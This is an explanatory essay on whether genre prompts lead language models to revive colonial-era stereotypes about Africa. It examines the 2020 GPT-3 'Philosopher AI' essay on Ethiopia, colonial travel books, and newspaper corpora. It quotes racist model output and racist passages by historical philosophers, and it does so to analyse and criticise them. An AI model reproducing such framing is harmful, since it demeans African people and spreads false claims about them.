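# How genre prompts revive historical stereotypes stored in language model training data

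## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They learn to do this from very large collections of human writing, including books from the period when European powers ruled most of Africa. Some of those books use colonial framing, which means describing a colonised people or place as timeless, savage, childlike, empty, exotic or in need of outside rule.

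A genre prompt asks for a particular kind of text, such as a philosophical essay, a short story or a travel piece. The claim is that genre prompts about African places can bring back colonial framing, because colonial-era writers often wrote about Africa in these genres. If so, someone who asks a model for the main facts about Ethiopia would get something like a modern encyclopaedia entry, while someone who asks for philosophy about Ethiopia, as a user of OpenAI's model GPT-3 did in 2020, might get an essay with nineteenth-century assumptions. No published experiment appears to have varied the genre of a request while keeping the place the same, so the evidence comes from studies that each test part of the claim.

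### How a prompt steers a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of its training. A program goes through a vast body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing documents of any kind. The procedure does not favour accurate, recent or decent text, so the model learns to continue an explorer's journal from the 1870s with more text like it.

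After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward the answers that raters prefer, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. This post-training adjusts the numbers that pretraining produced instead of starting over, so habits learned from old books can remain.

The wording of a prompt matters because each prediction depends on all the text so far. Researchers call this conditioning. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give one account of how it works. Real documents hold together from beginning to end, so a model predicts better if it works out what sort of document it is reading. Faced with a prompt, it does the same thing and continues in kind. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) puts the idea as a formula, which for a limited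 number of document types comes to this:

p(answer | prompt) = the sum, over all types, of p(answer | type, prompt) × p(type | prompt)

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions for each type of document, weighted by how probable that type is given the prompt. Xie and Liang proved their result for an idealised mixture of simple text-generating processes and tested it on a small artificial dataset. Their prompts consisted of worked examples, whereas a genre prompt only names a kind of text. Their work makes it plausible that the words "travel essay" shift a model towards travel essays, but it leaves open whether the shift is towards old ones.

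### Genre and register

Linguists distinguish register from genre, while AI researchers tend to use "genre" for both. In *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres*, Biber and Conrad (2012) define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use and has pervasive linguistic features that serve a function there. A sermon or a recipe, for example, has its own typical vocabulary, grammar and tone. Genre, according to *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022), usually refers to more formal properties of a document, such as the greeting that opens an email.

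The distinction between genre and register matters here because a user who asks for a genre also gets a register they may not have specified. The prompt "Write a travel piece about Lake Tanganyika" sets the form but leaves the tone to the model, and Victorian explorers and modern bloggers have written travel pieces in quite different language.

There is good evidence that the register of the training text affects what a model can do. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web text by register and trained a small model of 1.71 billion parameters on each. The model trained on instructions did well at physical reasoning but barely beat guessing on tests of world knowledge. The one trained on narrative text did better on social situations but poorly on science. The tests measured accuracy, not stereotyping. Each model was also trained mainly on one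 register, whereas a commercial model is trained on all of them and must select among them based on the prompt.

### Presence, selection and survival

The claim holds only if three things are true. Old text about Africa in the training data must contain colonial framing (presence). A genre prompt must give that text more influence on the output than a plain question does (selection). The framing must also still appear after post-training (survival). A study can establish presence without showing that selection occurs.

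An invented calculation shows how selection would work. Suppose that colonial framing occurs in 50% of old passages about a place and in 5% of modern ones. Suppose too that old text carries 4% of the weight when a user asks a plain question and 30% when the user asks for travel prose. The expected rates of framing in the answers are then:

- plain question: 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 5% = 6.8%
- travel prose: 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 5% = 18.5%

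The rate nearly triples although the training data are the same in both cases. None of these numbers is a measurement, and the jump from 4% to 30% most needs justification. If old text has its ordinary 4% share under a plain question, raising that to 30% would require travel prose to be about ten times as common in old writing about the place as in modern writing. For example, if travel prose made up 36% of the old text and 3.5% of the modern text, old travel prose would be 1.44% of all the text and modern travel prose 3.36%, so 30% of the travel prose would be old. If the genre were equally common in both periods, the weight would stay at 4%, however many old books the training data held.

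Travel writing may not meet that demanding condition. The web collection that Myntti and colleagues used contains about 545 billion tokens of narrative text, the class for news and blogs, and another 421 billion from advertisements and commercial sites. Those totals don't show how much of the text is about travel or Africa, and the register labels don't include dates. Still, tour operators and bloggers have very likely written a great deal about African destinations. Philosophical essays about a single African country are probably much scarcer, so a few old texts in that genre could influence a model more. The effect, if it exists, may therefore differ in size between genres.

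If post-training removed four out of five framings from every kind of answer, the invented rates would fall to about 1.4% for plain questions and 3.7% for travel prose, so travel prose would still contain 2.7 times as many. The gap would widen if developers concentrated on plain questions. Some kinds of framing should be easier to train away than others, because a rater will notice a passage that calls people savages but may well approve an attractive description of an empty landscape.

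### Rival explanations

A model could write colonial-sounding prose about Africa without drawing on colonial-era text, most obviously by drawing on modern writing. *How to Write about Africa*, by the Kenyan author Binyavanga Wainaina (2005), gives mock instructions for getting the continent wrong, recommending words such as "Timeless" and "Primordial" and a big red sunset. A review of his collected writing in the London Review of Books, also titled *How to Write about Africa*, describes his targets as travel writers, journalists and aid workers, who were working in 2005. In *An Image of Africa*, a February 1975 lecture on Joseph Conrad's novel *Heart of Darkness*, the Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe said that Conrad's picture of Africa "was and is the dominant image" in the Western imagination. He blamed television, cinema and newspapers as well as books. One of his examples is a *Christian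 Science Monitor* article that discussed the languages of immigrant children in several countries but called those of Indians and Nigerians in London "dialects".

The toy calculation shows why this alternative is hard to exclude. If old text stays at 4% of the weight and modern travel prose contains colonial framing 17.2% of the time, the answers contain it 18.5% of the time. This is the same figure as before, but with no shift towards old text. Counting stereotypes in a model's output is therefore not enough to distinguish the two situations.

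Old and modern text also don't separate cleanly, so a model that repeats Conrad's words may have learned them from one of his critics. Achebe called *Heart of Darkness* perhaps the most commonly prescribed twentieth-century novel in American university English courses. Conrad's sentences therefore recur in modern essays and study guides, and in Achebe's lecture, which quotes them at length to condemn them.

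Alternatively, vivid genres may invite this sort of imagery about any place. *Taming the Sublime in Darkest Africa* (Libby, 2005) describes how the explorers Henry Morton Stanley and Richard Burton wrote of African people and landscapes in "the register of the sublime", a style that expresses awe at something vast and dangerous. European writers also used that style for the Alps. Settling the question requires a comparison between places. If a model's travel piece about Norway is as full of ancient silence and empty distance as its piece about Namibia, the imagery comes from the genre and has little to do with Africa.

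The question may also have been leading. A user who asks why a country has remained stuck in the past has already described it as unchanging, and a model that continues the thought is building on the user's premise. This objection is strongest against single striking outputs, because readers often see the answer without the exact prompt. The rival explanations can also operate alongside one another and the claim itself. All of them would apply to a leading question in a vivid genre, put to a model trained on both Stanley and modern newspapers.

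### A coding scheme for colonial framing

To compare outputs, researchers need an agreed coding scheme. This is a set of categories that readers, called coders, apply to each passage to decide whether it contains colonial framing. The six parts of the definition can serve as the categories, and each is based on a critic's description of the pattern in older or modern writing.

Two of those critics are Achebe and Wainaina. The anthropologist Johannes Fabian, in *Time and the Other* (1983), accused his own discipline of a "denial of coevalness", a "persistent and systematic tendency" (quoted in *Times of the other*) to place the people studied in a time other than the writer's present. Mary Louise Pratt's *Imperial eyes* examined European travel and exploration writing since 1700 as both a genre and an ideology. She argued, among other things, that scientific travellers left indigenous people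 out of their descriptions of the landscape. Edward Said, in *Orientalism*, argued that the Orient was "almost a European invention". He was writing about the Middle East and Asia, so applying his account of exoticism to Africa extends it.

| Part | What the coder looks for | Short example | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelessness | People or places that belong to an earlier age or never change | "We were wanderers on a prehistoric earth" (Conrad) | Fabian |
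| Savagery | People as frenzied, violent or close to animals | "a burst of yells, a whirl of black limbs" (Conrad) | Achebe |
| Childlikeness | Adults as immature or needing discipline | A servant who "behaves like a seven-year-old and needs a firm hand" | Wainaina |
| Emptiness | Inhabited land without its inhabitants | "the Land of Wide Empty Spaces" (Wainaina's parody) | Pratt |
| Exoticism | Strangeness and romance as the main interest of a place | "a place of romance, exotic beings" | Said |
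| Need for outside rule | Order or rescue that can only come from abroad | "without your intervention and your important book, Africa is doomed" | Wainaina |

Coders should score each part separately, since a passage can be exotic without being savage. Only Wainaina wrote anything like a checklist, and he meant it as satire, so turning these criticisms into measurements takes some care. Emptiness is the hardest part to detect automatically, because it consists of leaving people out, and a search for offensive words will not find that.

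Counting every present-tense description as a sign of timelessness would overstate how often it occurs. Sinclair (1993), a critic of Fabian, argues in *The Present Tense Again* that anthropologists' use of the present tense follows a convention found in all science. "The Dogon grow millet" is therefore not evidence of timelessness unless the text adds something further, such as a statement that they have always done so and always will.

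Fiction raises the different problem of whose view a sentence expresses. Conrad's defenders say that the attitudes in *Heart of Darkness* belong to its narrator, Marlow, and that the novel may criticize them. Achebe replied that Conrad never hints at another frame of reference by which a reader could judge Marlow. The novelist Caryl Phillips later discussed the dispute with Achebe in person in *Was Joseph Conrad Really a Racist* (2007), and struggled to understand why the book had such a hold on him. Achebe's reply suggests a workable rule of recording whether anything else in a story contradicts the character who uses the framing.

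Coders also need to apply the scheme to old text without assuming the result. Huigen (2008), in *Imperial eyes van de postkoloniale criticus*, accuses Pratt of reading eighteenth-century travel books on South Africa very selectively. Pratt's main example is John Barrow, a British colonial official whose landscapes she finds empty of people. Huigen shows that Barrow wrote at length about the Xhosa, partly from conversations with the chief Ngqika, and blamed the settlers for robbing the Khoikhoi of their livelihood. Travellers before 1700 had mostly repeated stock insults about the Khoikhoi, but many of their eighteenth-century successors were sympathetic to the people they met and harsh about Dutch rule. Presence is therefore a rate that differs by century and by author, and the 50% in the toy calculation could be far off for a given set of books. A sympathetic account can still contain the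 framing, however. The army doctor Hinrich Lichtenstein wrote that he esteemed the people he travelled among more with every hour, and in the same sentence called them half civilised.

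## GPT-3 writes philosophy about Ethiopia, 2020

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in the summer of 2020. The model had not yet had any post-training and continued whatever text it received. Developers who wanted a certain kind of answer had to write an opening that led into it, which they called prompt engineering.

The programmer Murat Ayfer used GPT-3 to build an app called Philosopher AI. A user typed a question or topic, and the app returned a short essay in several blocks. In *Philosopher AI*, a launch note on Product Hunt, Ayfer described the project as an experiment in giving GPT-3 a fairly consistent persona that tried to avoid inappropriate content. Each query therefore reached GPT-3 inside a longer text, which the user did not see and the note does not quote. The wording of that text matters because a persona modelled on a nineteenth-century sage would push essays on any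 subject towards old prose.

### The query and the essay

In September 2020 the data scientist Vinay Prabhu gave the app a series of queries beginning with "What ails". Strickland (2021) reports in the IEEE Spectrum article *OpenAI's GPT-3 Speaks!* that they included "What ails modern feminism?" and "What ails critical race theory?", and that several answers were offensive. Prabhu's friend Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, posted on Twitter an essay about what ails Ethiopia.

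Strickland printed part of the essay, in which GPT-3 wrote that Ethiopia's problems might come either from its ethnic diversity or simply from having a mostly black population, which would have had the same problems in any country. It added that "africa has had more than enough time to prove itself incapable of self-government". The MIT Technology Review article *How to make a chatbot that isn't racist or sexist* (Heaven, 2020) also quotes the app on Ethiopia's problems, in a passage that calls Ethiopia "a country whose existence cannot be justified". The two passages may come from the same essay.

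The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, preserves Birhane's post in *Incident 356* and dates the incident to 15 September. Birhane called the text factually wrong and grossly racist, and said it portrayed "a tired and cliched Western perception of Ethiopia". The post described the request as "generate a philosophical text about Ethiopia". This fairly describes what the app did, but leaving out the words "what ails" makes the request sound more neutral than it was.

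Ayfer's app had a filter that refused some queries outright. Reporters tested it later that month for The Next Web's *GPT-3's bigotry is exactly why devs shouldn't use the internet to train AI* (2020). The app refused "Black people" and nearly every other query containing "black", and it refused to discuss white people. It declined to answer "how do we heal the racial divide in America?" but responded to "how do we end racism?" with text that the reporters called blatantly racist. The query "what is a transsexual?" produced an offensive answer the first time and a refusal the second, apparently because Ayfer was adjusting the filter during their tests. The refusal message also changed, from suggesting that the AI did not want to answer to explaining that the developers had blocked the query.

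The filter seems to have checked what users typed more strictly than what GPT-3 wrote. It let through a query about Ethiopia and an essay that blamed the country's troubles on its black population. If the filter worked the same way on 15 September, it also affected which outputs became famous. Users could hardly ask the app about race, so racist text was most likely to appear in response to queries on related subjects, such as African countries.

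OpenAI's comments that month concerned bias in general. In a statement to Fortune, a spokesperson called bias and toxicity "a hard, industry-wide issue" and said that restricting access to GPT-3 was an effective preventive measure (Vanian, 2020, *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic*). The company also said that it reviewed every proposed app before launch. Among other things, it asked how open-ended the app was, and an app that writes essays on almost any topic is extremely open-ended.

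### Hume, Kant and Hegel on Africa

The claim about genre prompts has obvious appeal here because some of the most famous European philosophers wrote about Africans with open contempt. David Hume added a footnote to his essay *Of National Characters* in 1753, saying that he was "apt to suspect the negroes" to be "naturally inferior to the whites" and that they had no arts or sciences. When he heard of a learned black man in Jamaica, he compared him to a parrot that speaks a few words plainly.

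Immanuel Kant wrote in *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764) that Africans had "by nature no feeling that rises above the trifling", and he cited Hume's challenge to name a single black person who had shown talent.

G. W. F. Hegel wrote about Africa at greater length in his lectures on the philosophy of history, which he gave in Berlin between 1822 and 1831. He called it "the land of childhood" and said that it had "no movement or development to exhibit". He considered slavery unjust but wanted to abolish it gradually, because he thought people had to mature before they could be free. He took many of his examples from missionaries and travellers. In *Hegel at the Court of the Ashanti* (1998), the philosopher Robert Bernasconi compared these examples with their sources and found that Hegel had exaggerated the violence. Philosophy and travel writing about Africa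 therefore overlapped, and a model could learn the same story from either.

Old philosophical prose also expressed attitudes other than contempt. The Scottish philosopher James Beattie attacked Hume's footnote in 1770, arguing that Hume could not know what he asserted and that the empires of Mexico and Peru contradicted it. Kant himself, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), condemned Europeans for treating inhabited lands, including African ones, as if they belonged to nobody. Samuel Johnson's tale *Rasselas* (1759), probably the best-known philosophical work in English with an Ethiopian hero, has an Abyssinian prince and the poet Imlac discuss happiness in the same elevated language that Johnson used for everyone else.

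### How well the essay matches

The table applies the six-part coding scheme to the passages that the two magazines printed and to the philosophers.

| Part | GPT-3 on Ethiopia | The philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Timelessness | Partial: time has passed without improvement | Hegel: "no movement or development to exhibit" |
| Savagery | Absent | Hegel: man in a "completely wild and untamed state" |
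| Childlikeness | At most implied | Hegel: "the land of childhood" |
| Emptiness | Absent | Kant criticises it in 1795 |
| Exoticism | Absent | Hegel's stories of sorcery and cannibalism |
| Need for outside rule | Strong: "incapable of self-government" | Hegel on gradual abolition |

Only one part clearly matches. The essay's most offensive idea, that a black population would have these problems anywhere, does not fit the scheme because it concerns inherited inferiority. That idea is close to Hume's, but it has also been common in racist writing ever since.

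The sentence about self-government does not fit Hegel's views. He thought that Africa stood outside history, so he could not have complained that it had had "more than enough time." A writer who makes that complaint is judging a past period of African self-government, which sounds more like commentary from after the 1960s, when most African colonies had become independent. The complaint is also odd when applied to Ethiopia, which governed itself throughout the colonial period except during the Italian occupation of 1936 to 1941.

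Hegel's harshest remarks concern what he called Africa proper, south of the Sahara, which he distinguished from the Nile valley. He did not have Ethiopia in mind either. He thought Egypt had probably received its culture from Ethiopia, by which he meant the ancient kingdom around Meroe, in present-day Sudan.

A closer colonial parallel comes from politics. In September 1935, a month before invading, the Italian government submitted a memorandum to the League of Nations arguing that Ethiopia was too barbarous to remain a member. The essay's phrase "a country whose existence cannot be justified" would have fit in that memorandum. Colonial-era text could therefore have contributed to the essay even if Hegel did not, but in that case the source would have been political argument, and the request for philosophy would explain less of what GPT-3 wrote.

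Modern text is at least as plausible a source. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, whose work Vanian describes, found that the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, included articles shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit banned in June 2020 for breaking its hate speech rules. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enlarged version of that data, among other sources.

GPT-3's training data also included two collections of books, as Chan (2022) notes in *GPT-3 and InstructGPT*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that 16% of the training text came from these collections but does not list the books in them. Hegel's may well have been among them. Like Conrad, he would also have appeared in the writing of critics who quote him to condemn him.

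GPT-3 was poor at distinguishing a quoted view from an endorsed one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports an early test in which researchers asked GPT-3 to summarize a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* that mocks a male fantasy about women who resist just enough to make their submission feel earned. Six of the nine summaries, in English and French, changed the passage's values. One stated as fact that Western women want men who are their superiors. A model that loses irony in this way could turn a modern critic's account of Hegel into text that sounds like his own writing.

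### Testing the inference

Prabhu's question, "What ails Ethiopia?", was leading because it presupposes that something is wrong with the country. It also sounds like the headline of an opinion column, so it may have drawn GPT-3 towards political commentary despite the prompt's philosophical framing. The same template produced offensive essays about modern feminism, which Hume, Kant and Hegel never wrote about. They and their contemporaries did write dismissively about women, so old philosophy may still have influenced those essays. But the simplest explanation for both results is that prompts inviting GPT-3 to find fault led it to produce hostile text.

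Asking GPT-3 what ails Greece or Britain would have provided a useful comparison, since columnists have often written harshly about both. If it had also written that Greece could not justify its existence, the Ethiopian answer would look much less specific to Africa. Another useful test would have been to ask the same question about Ethiopia without Ayfer's hidden text. Neither comparison appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the answer was due to philosophy, the country or the question.

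GPT-3 also produced racial stereotypes in experiments that didn't ask for philosophy. Brown, Mann and colleagues varied the racial term in openings such as "The Black man was very", had the model complete each one 800 times, and scored how positive the accompanying words were. The words accompanying "Black" scored lowest in five of the seven model sizes they tested. Chan describes an experiment by Abid and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and found violence in 66 of 100 completions. The share fell sharply when they named another religious group. Because the phrase opens a familiar kind of joke, this test kept the genre constant while changing the people. The Ethiopian case lacks that comparison, as well as one that keeps the people constant and changes the genre.

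Prabhu told Strickland that the app sometimes gave opposite answers to the same query and that not all its answers were bad. In his experiments, it usually took two or three attempts to get something deeply offensive. Taken literally, that is a high rate, between a third and a half, but it covers several queries he tried while looking for failures, so it is not a rate for Ethiopia.

The invented rates in the earlier calculation show that a few attempts reveal little about whether the genre matters. If 6.8% of answers to a plain question contain colonial framing, someone who asks three times has a 19% chance of seeing it at least once. If a genre prompt raises the rate to 18.5%, the chance is 46%, so seeing it is only about 2.4 times as likely when the genre matters. The evidence is weaker still because people rarely post dull answers. If 1,000 people each asked a plain question three times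 at the lower rate, about 190 of them would have an example of colonial framing to post.

The incident is weak evidence for selection, one of the three conditions. It shows that a philosophical framing and a question about an African country could together produce an argument for outside rule, as the claim predicts, but several rival explanations predict the same result. The incident provides no direct evidence of presence, since nobody traced the sentences to a source. It also could not have tested survival, because GPT-3 had not yet undergone the relevant training.

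### After GPT-3

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 post-trained on human ratings, its default model for developers. According to Chan, the new model produced 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was no better on bias. Toxicity tests measure abusive language, while bias tests measure differences in how a model treats groups of people. An essay that politely doubts whether Africans can govern themselves might pass a toxicity test but fail a bias test. Early post-training may therefore have made such an essay less crude without changing its argument.

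OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so researchers can no longer use the company's service to run the missing comparisons on the model that Prabhu used. Results from newer models cannot replace those comparisons, but they indicate what framing to look for. *Insidious by Design* (2026) tested four models on stories, not philosophy. It found that the stories were not obviously racist and mostly portrayed African characters with sympathy, but that those about characters with Black African names showed a consistent pattern of poverty and constraint. Anyone repeating the Ethiopian query today would therefore need readers who can recognise a condescending argument in polite prose.

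## Africa in digitised travel books, newspapers and parliamentary debates

The toy calculation assumed that half of all old passages about an African place contain colonial framing. Nobody appears to have measured the real figure, but researchers have analysed enormous collections of old print by computer, and their results give some idea of what the writers discussed and which words they used. These results are evidence about presence, and they would also bear on selection if they showed that old travel books or philosophy used the framing more than other writing of the same period.

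### Five centuries of travel books

The economists Kerby, Moradi and Odendaal (2025) assembled the broadest collection about Africa for *African time travellers*. They searched the Internet Archive, Google Books and the French library site Gallica for words such as "voyage" and "expedition" together with historical names of African places, and added titles from reference works. Of the 2,464 documents they found, 855 had English text good enough to use, and these make up the collection's 237,741 pages. In their summary for the African Economic History Network, also titled *African Time Travellers*, they count 712 journeys by 605 travellers.

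The corpus stops at 1900 because the economists wanted to learn about Africa before European rule took hold across the continent. It therefore includes travel books from the years of exploration and conquest, but none from the following sixty years, when Europeans governed most of Africa.

To find out what the books discuss, Kerby and colleagues used a structural topic model. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur on the same pages. It treats each page as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities:

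p(word | page) = the sum, over all topics, of (the topic's share of the page) × p(word | topic)

Suppose a page is 75% hunting and 25% trade. If "elephant" makes up 2% of the words in the hunting topic and 0.4% of those in the trade topic, where ivory comes up, its expected rate on the page is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 0.4% = 1.6%.

The software works backwards from the words on all the pages, adjusting the topic shares and word lists until they fit the actual counts as well as possible. The method is called "structural" because it lets a topic's expected share depend on facts about the book, in this case the traveller's occupation, the region and the period. The software cannot name the topics or determine how many there should be. Kerby and colleagues chose 25 after some statistical tests, then read each topic's most typical words and labelled it.

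The table combines the 25 topics into broader subjects, using the shares in their 2022 working paper.

| Subject | Topics | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape, animals, weather and the routine of travel | Camping, river navigation, zoology and hunting, geology, seafaring, climate | 29.1% |
| Government and war | Imperialism, diplomacy, conflict, European settlement | 19.0% |
| Egypt, the Holy Land and ancient buildings | Fertile Crescent, religious tourism, architecture, Egyptology | 14.5% |
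| Religion | Christian values, prayer, evangelization | 14.2% |
| Trade, crops and health | Trade and commerce, health and medicine | 7.7% |
| People's bodies and dress | Ethnography | 3.9% |
| Other | Early exploration, luxury, East African expeditions, publishers' pages | 11.6% |

Travellers evidently wrote far more about rivers, camps and treaties than about what Africans looked like. Much of what they recorded was practical. Accounts of 623 of the 712 journeys mention maize, for example, and by the 1870s about 80% of accounts from West, Central and East Africa mentioned quinine or a related malaria remedy.

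A page's topic is a poor guide to its framing. A page about geology counts as geology whether or not the traveller mentions the farmers in the valley, so the model cannot detect whether a page portrays the land as empty. The share of condescending writing could also be higher than the 3.9% on bodies and dress. The topic that the economists called Christian values is larger, at 6.0%, and its typical words include "heathen", "polygamy" and "sinful" as well as "children" and "wife".

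Kerby and colleagues had worried that the method would produce a list of racist terms, but most of the words looked fairly neutral on their own. They give the example of "dark" and "continent", harmless words that together form a well-known cliché, and concede that the method may miss subtle racism. It would work better to have coders read 400 randomly drawn pages and apply the six-part scheme, which could estimate the share with colonial framing to within about five percentage points.

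One result does seem to match the savagery part of the scheme. Kerby and colleagues found that the ethnography topic tends to occur in the same documents as the zoology topic, and concluded that travellers treated African people much as they treated animals. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The strongest correlation between any two topics in their network is only 0.062, where 1 would be a perfect match. The most distinctive words in the ethnography topic also include "quill-feathers", "mandible", "tarsi" and "rufous", which come from descriptions of birds. Its most common words, such as "head", "neck", "skin" and "feathers", could describe either a bird or a person in ceremonial dress, so the software probably combined pages about birds with pages about people, which would explain why the topic occurs alongside zoology.

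### How the travel books vary

Imperialism and diplomacy suddenly became prominent subjects in the books around 1800 and remained so until the end of the century. Coverage of conflict grew steadily from 1600. Prayer was a common subject around 1700 and then declined, while hunting and zoology expanded mainly after 1800. A model continuing a seventeenth-century voyage in the same manner would therefore write about anchorages and gold, while one continuing an account from the 1880s would be more likely to mention protectorates and big game. Calls for outside rule probably appear mostly in the later books, although nobody has counted them.

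Content also varied with the writer's occupation. Missionaries devoted about 2.6 times as much of their text to Christian values as other travellers did, and soldiers devoted about twice as much to conflict. This is the closest the study comes to comparing genres, since mission reports and campaign memoirs are different kinds of travel writing. But the corpus was limited to travel accounts by design, so it cannot be used to test whether they contain more colonial framing than novels, philosophy or encyclopaedias from the same years.

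Journeys to North Africa fill 46% of the pages and those to Central Africa under 5%, which is why Egypt and the Holy Land take up so much of the table. Many of those pages describe temples and mosques, and the words typical of the luxury topic, such as "palace", "marble" and "silver", also come mainly from the north. A model that learned about African travel from this corpus might describe Cairo as exotic and the Congo as wild. An average rate for the whole continent would hide that difference.

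Kerby and colleagues were surprised that their topic model produced no topic about slavery, because they knew that travellers met slave caravans and visited slave markets. Words about slavery appeared only in the lists for imperialism. The travellers may have mentioned slavery too briefly, or in too many different contexts, for the software to group the references. Topic models detect concentrated discussion and can easily miss a remark that recurs once every twenty pages. Colonial framing may often appear in such scattered remarks, for instance as an adjective in an account of crossing a river.

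### Collocates and word embeddings

To study how writers used a particular word, researchers look at the words around it. A collocate is a word that appears near another more often than chance would predict. In an invented collection of 10,000 sentences from the 1920s, "native" occurs in 200 sentences and "tax" in 100. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 sentences. If they actually appear together in 8, four times as many, "tax" is a collocate of "native". A common measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and expected counts, here log₂(8/2) = 2. A score of 0 means that the words appear together only as often as chance predicts.

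A word embedding turns this kind of information into a list of numbers. Suppose that "native" shares 8 sentences with "tax" and 1 with "plant". Its list is then (8, 1). In a collection of the same size from the 1820s, when writers used the word more often for vegetation, the list might be (1, 8). Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common:

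(8 × 1 + 1 × 8) / (√65 × √65) = 16/65 ≈ 0.25

The low figure suggests that the word's meaning had changed. *Abolitionist Networks* (2021), a study of nineteenth-century American activist newspapers, states the general principle that when a word appears in different contexts than before, its meaning has probably changed. Real embeddings usually contain 100 or 300 numbers per word. The software learns them by predicting neighbouring words, so the individual numbers have no simple interpretation.

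Neither measure accounts for the writer's opinion. In *Native Life in South Africa* (1916), the journalist Sol Plaatje attacked the law that barred black South Africans from buying land in most of the country. He wrote that it had made the native "a pariah in the land of his birth". A program that collects the words near "native" would combine his protest with the speeches of the ministers he was attacking.

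### The words "native" and "indigène"

Linguists have studied the colonial history of "native" more closely with African sources than that of any other English word. In *When natives became Africans*, Fitzmaurice (2017) traced the word from 1890 to 1960 through British newspapers, Cabinet papers, official despatches, parliamentary debates, the journal of the Royal African Society, and private letters and memoirs. She found the word with computer searches and then read the passages closely, so she explains how its meaning changed but does not count how often each sense occurred.

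At first, "native" had no single colonial meaning. An English novel of 1800 refers to "the odious natives in their neighbourhood", and white people born in Australia formed an Australian Natives' Association in 1871 to distinguish themselves from newer immigrants. In southern Africa, however, "native" became the official category for indigenous subjects in the early twentieth century, and white colonists adopted it as a name for a race. They kept using it this way while British officials were dropping it as they gave up the colonies.

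Given this history, the coding scheme cannot treat every use of the word as colonial framing, because the word could be a legal category, an insult or a plain statement of where someone was born. The history also suggests that official prose did as much as travel writing to establish the colonial sense. If a model learns that sense, a request for an administrative report might bring it out more reliably than a request for a travel piece.

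Fitzmaurice also describes colonial language that went out of public use and later returned. The historian Rory Pilossof found that white farmers in Zimbabwe kept using the language of the 1970s war in private after independence in 1980. It reappeared in public when the government began seizing farms in 2000. Text from the early 2000s can therefore contain phrases from the 1970s, and a researcher who traced a model's phrase to this language could easily date the source thirty years too early.

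French has a similar word, "indigène", which can describe a plant or a person. In *Disentangling language change*, Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025) collected 210,305 sentences containing it from about 72,000 French National Library books published between 1825 and 1950. They expected colonial uses to replace botanical ones as France developed the separate legal code it applied to colonial subjects from 1881 to 1946.

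The researchers used a language model to turn each occurrence of the word into 1,024 numbers that reflected the sentence around it. The averages for each 25-year period were almost identical, which hid the change in meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to re-express each list of numbers using only 8 active features out of a possible 4,096. This limit encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable use of the word. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each feature by comparing sentences that activated it with sentences that did not. A smaller model then tested whether the descriptions fitted other sentences, and 281 features passed.

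The result matched their expectation. Features for plants and farming became less common after 1875, while those for colonial administration and law rose sharply. One early feature concerned French beet sugar, which merchants called "indigène" to distinguish it from sugar grown in the colonies. Another, labelled "Exploration, danger, mystery, 'some native'", looks very much like the register of an adventure story, which suggests that this register was regular enough for a program to pick out without help.

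The library assigns genre labels, so Matthews and colleagues might have been able to test whether that feature was more common in travel books than in legal ones. But many of the books had no label, and the study compares only periods. It also covers the whole French empire. Some of the legal history comes from Algeria, but another feature concerns Catholic priests in China.

### Dutch, Caribbean and British newspapers

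Newspapers let researchers compare writing for similar readers over long periods. In *Tracing Colonial Discourse in Dutch Historical Newspapers*, Zhu, Paccosi and van Erp (2025) studied articles from 1860 to 1960 in the liberal *Algemeen Handelsblad* and the more conservative *De Telegraaf*. They trained separate embeddings for each newspaper in each of three periods, then tracked terms that Dutch museums now regard as problematic.

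In the 1860–1899 embeddings for *De Telegraaf*, the nearest neighbours of the Dutch counterpart of "negro" were a word for a primitive native, two colonial terms for southern Africans and the words for "mulatto" and "slavery". By 1940–1960, its neighbours in *Algemeen Handelsblad* included "Alabama". Zhu and colleagues conclude that the word moved from Dutch colonial discussion towards American race relations. Its similarity to the earliest period hardly changed between the second and third periods, so someone who looked only at the scores would have thought its use was stable.

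Zhu and colleagues' account of "primitief" ("primitive") is less convincing. They write that in both newspapers the word changed from a racial description of colonised people to a general word for old-fashioned or crude things. This fits *De Telegraaf*, where its early neighbours include the words for "tribe" and "barbaric". In *Algemeen Handelsblad*, however, the early neighbours are terms such as "kohier" (a tax register) and "heffingspercentage" (the rate of a levy). Dutch officials called the first version of a tax register "primitief" and later additions "suppletoir", which is also among the neighbours, so the early result for that newspaper probably comes from tax notices.

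This mistake shows how strongly the kind of article affects a word's associations. Similarly, "Moor" had quite different neighbours in the embeddings of two Dutch newspapers from the same century. In the early *De Telegraaf* they were words for Arabs, Muslims and Turks. In *Algemeen Handelsblad* they were Laertes, Cassio, Rodolfo and Germont, characters in plays and operas. The first set of articles apparently consisted of foreign news and the second of theatre reviews.

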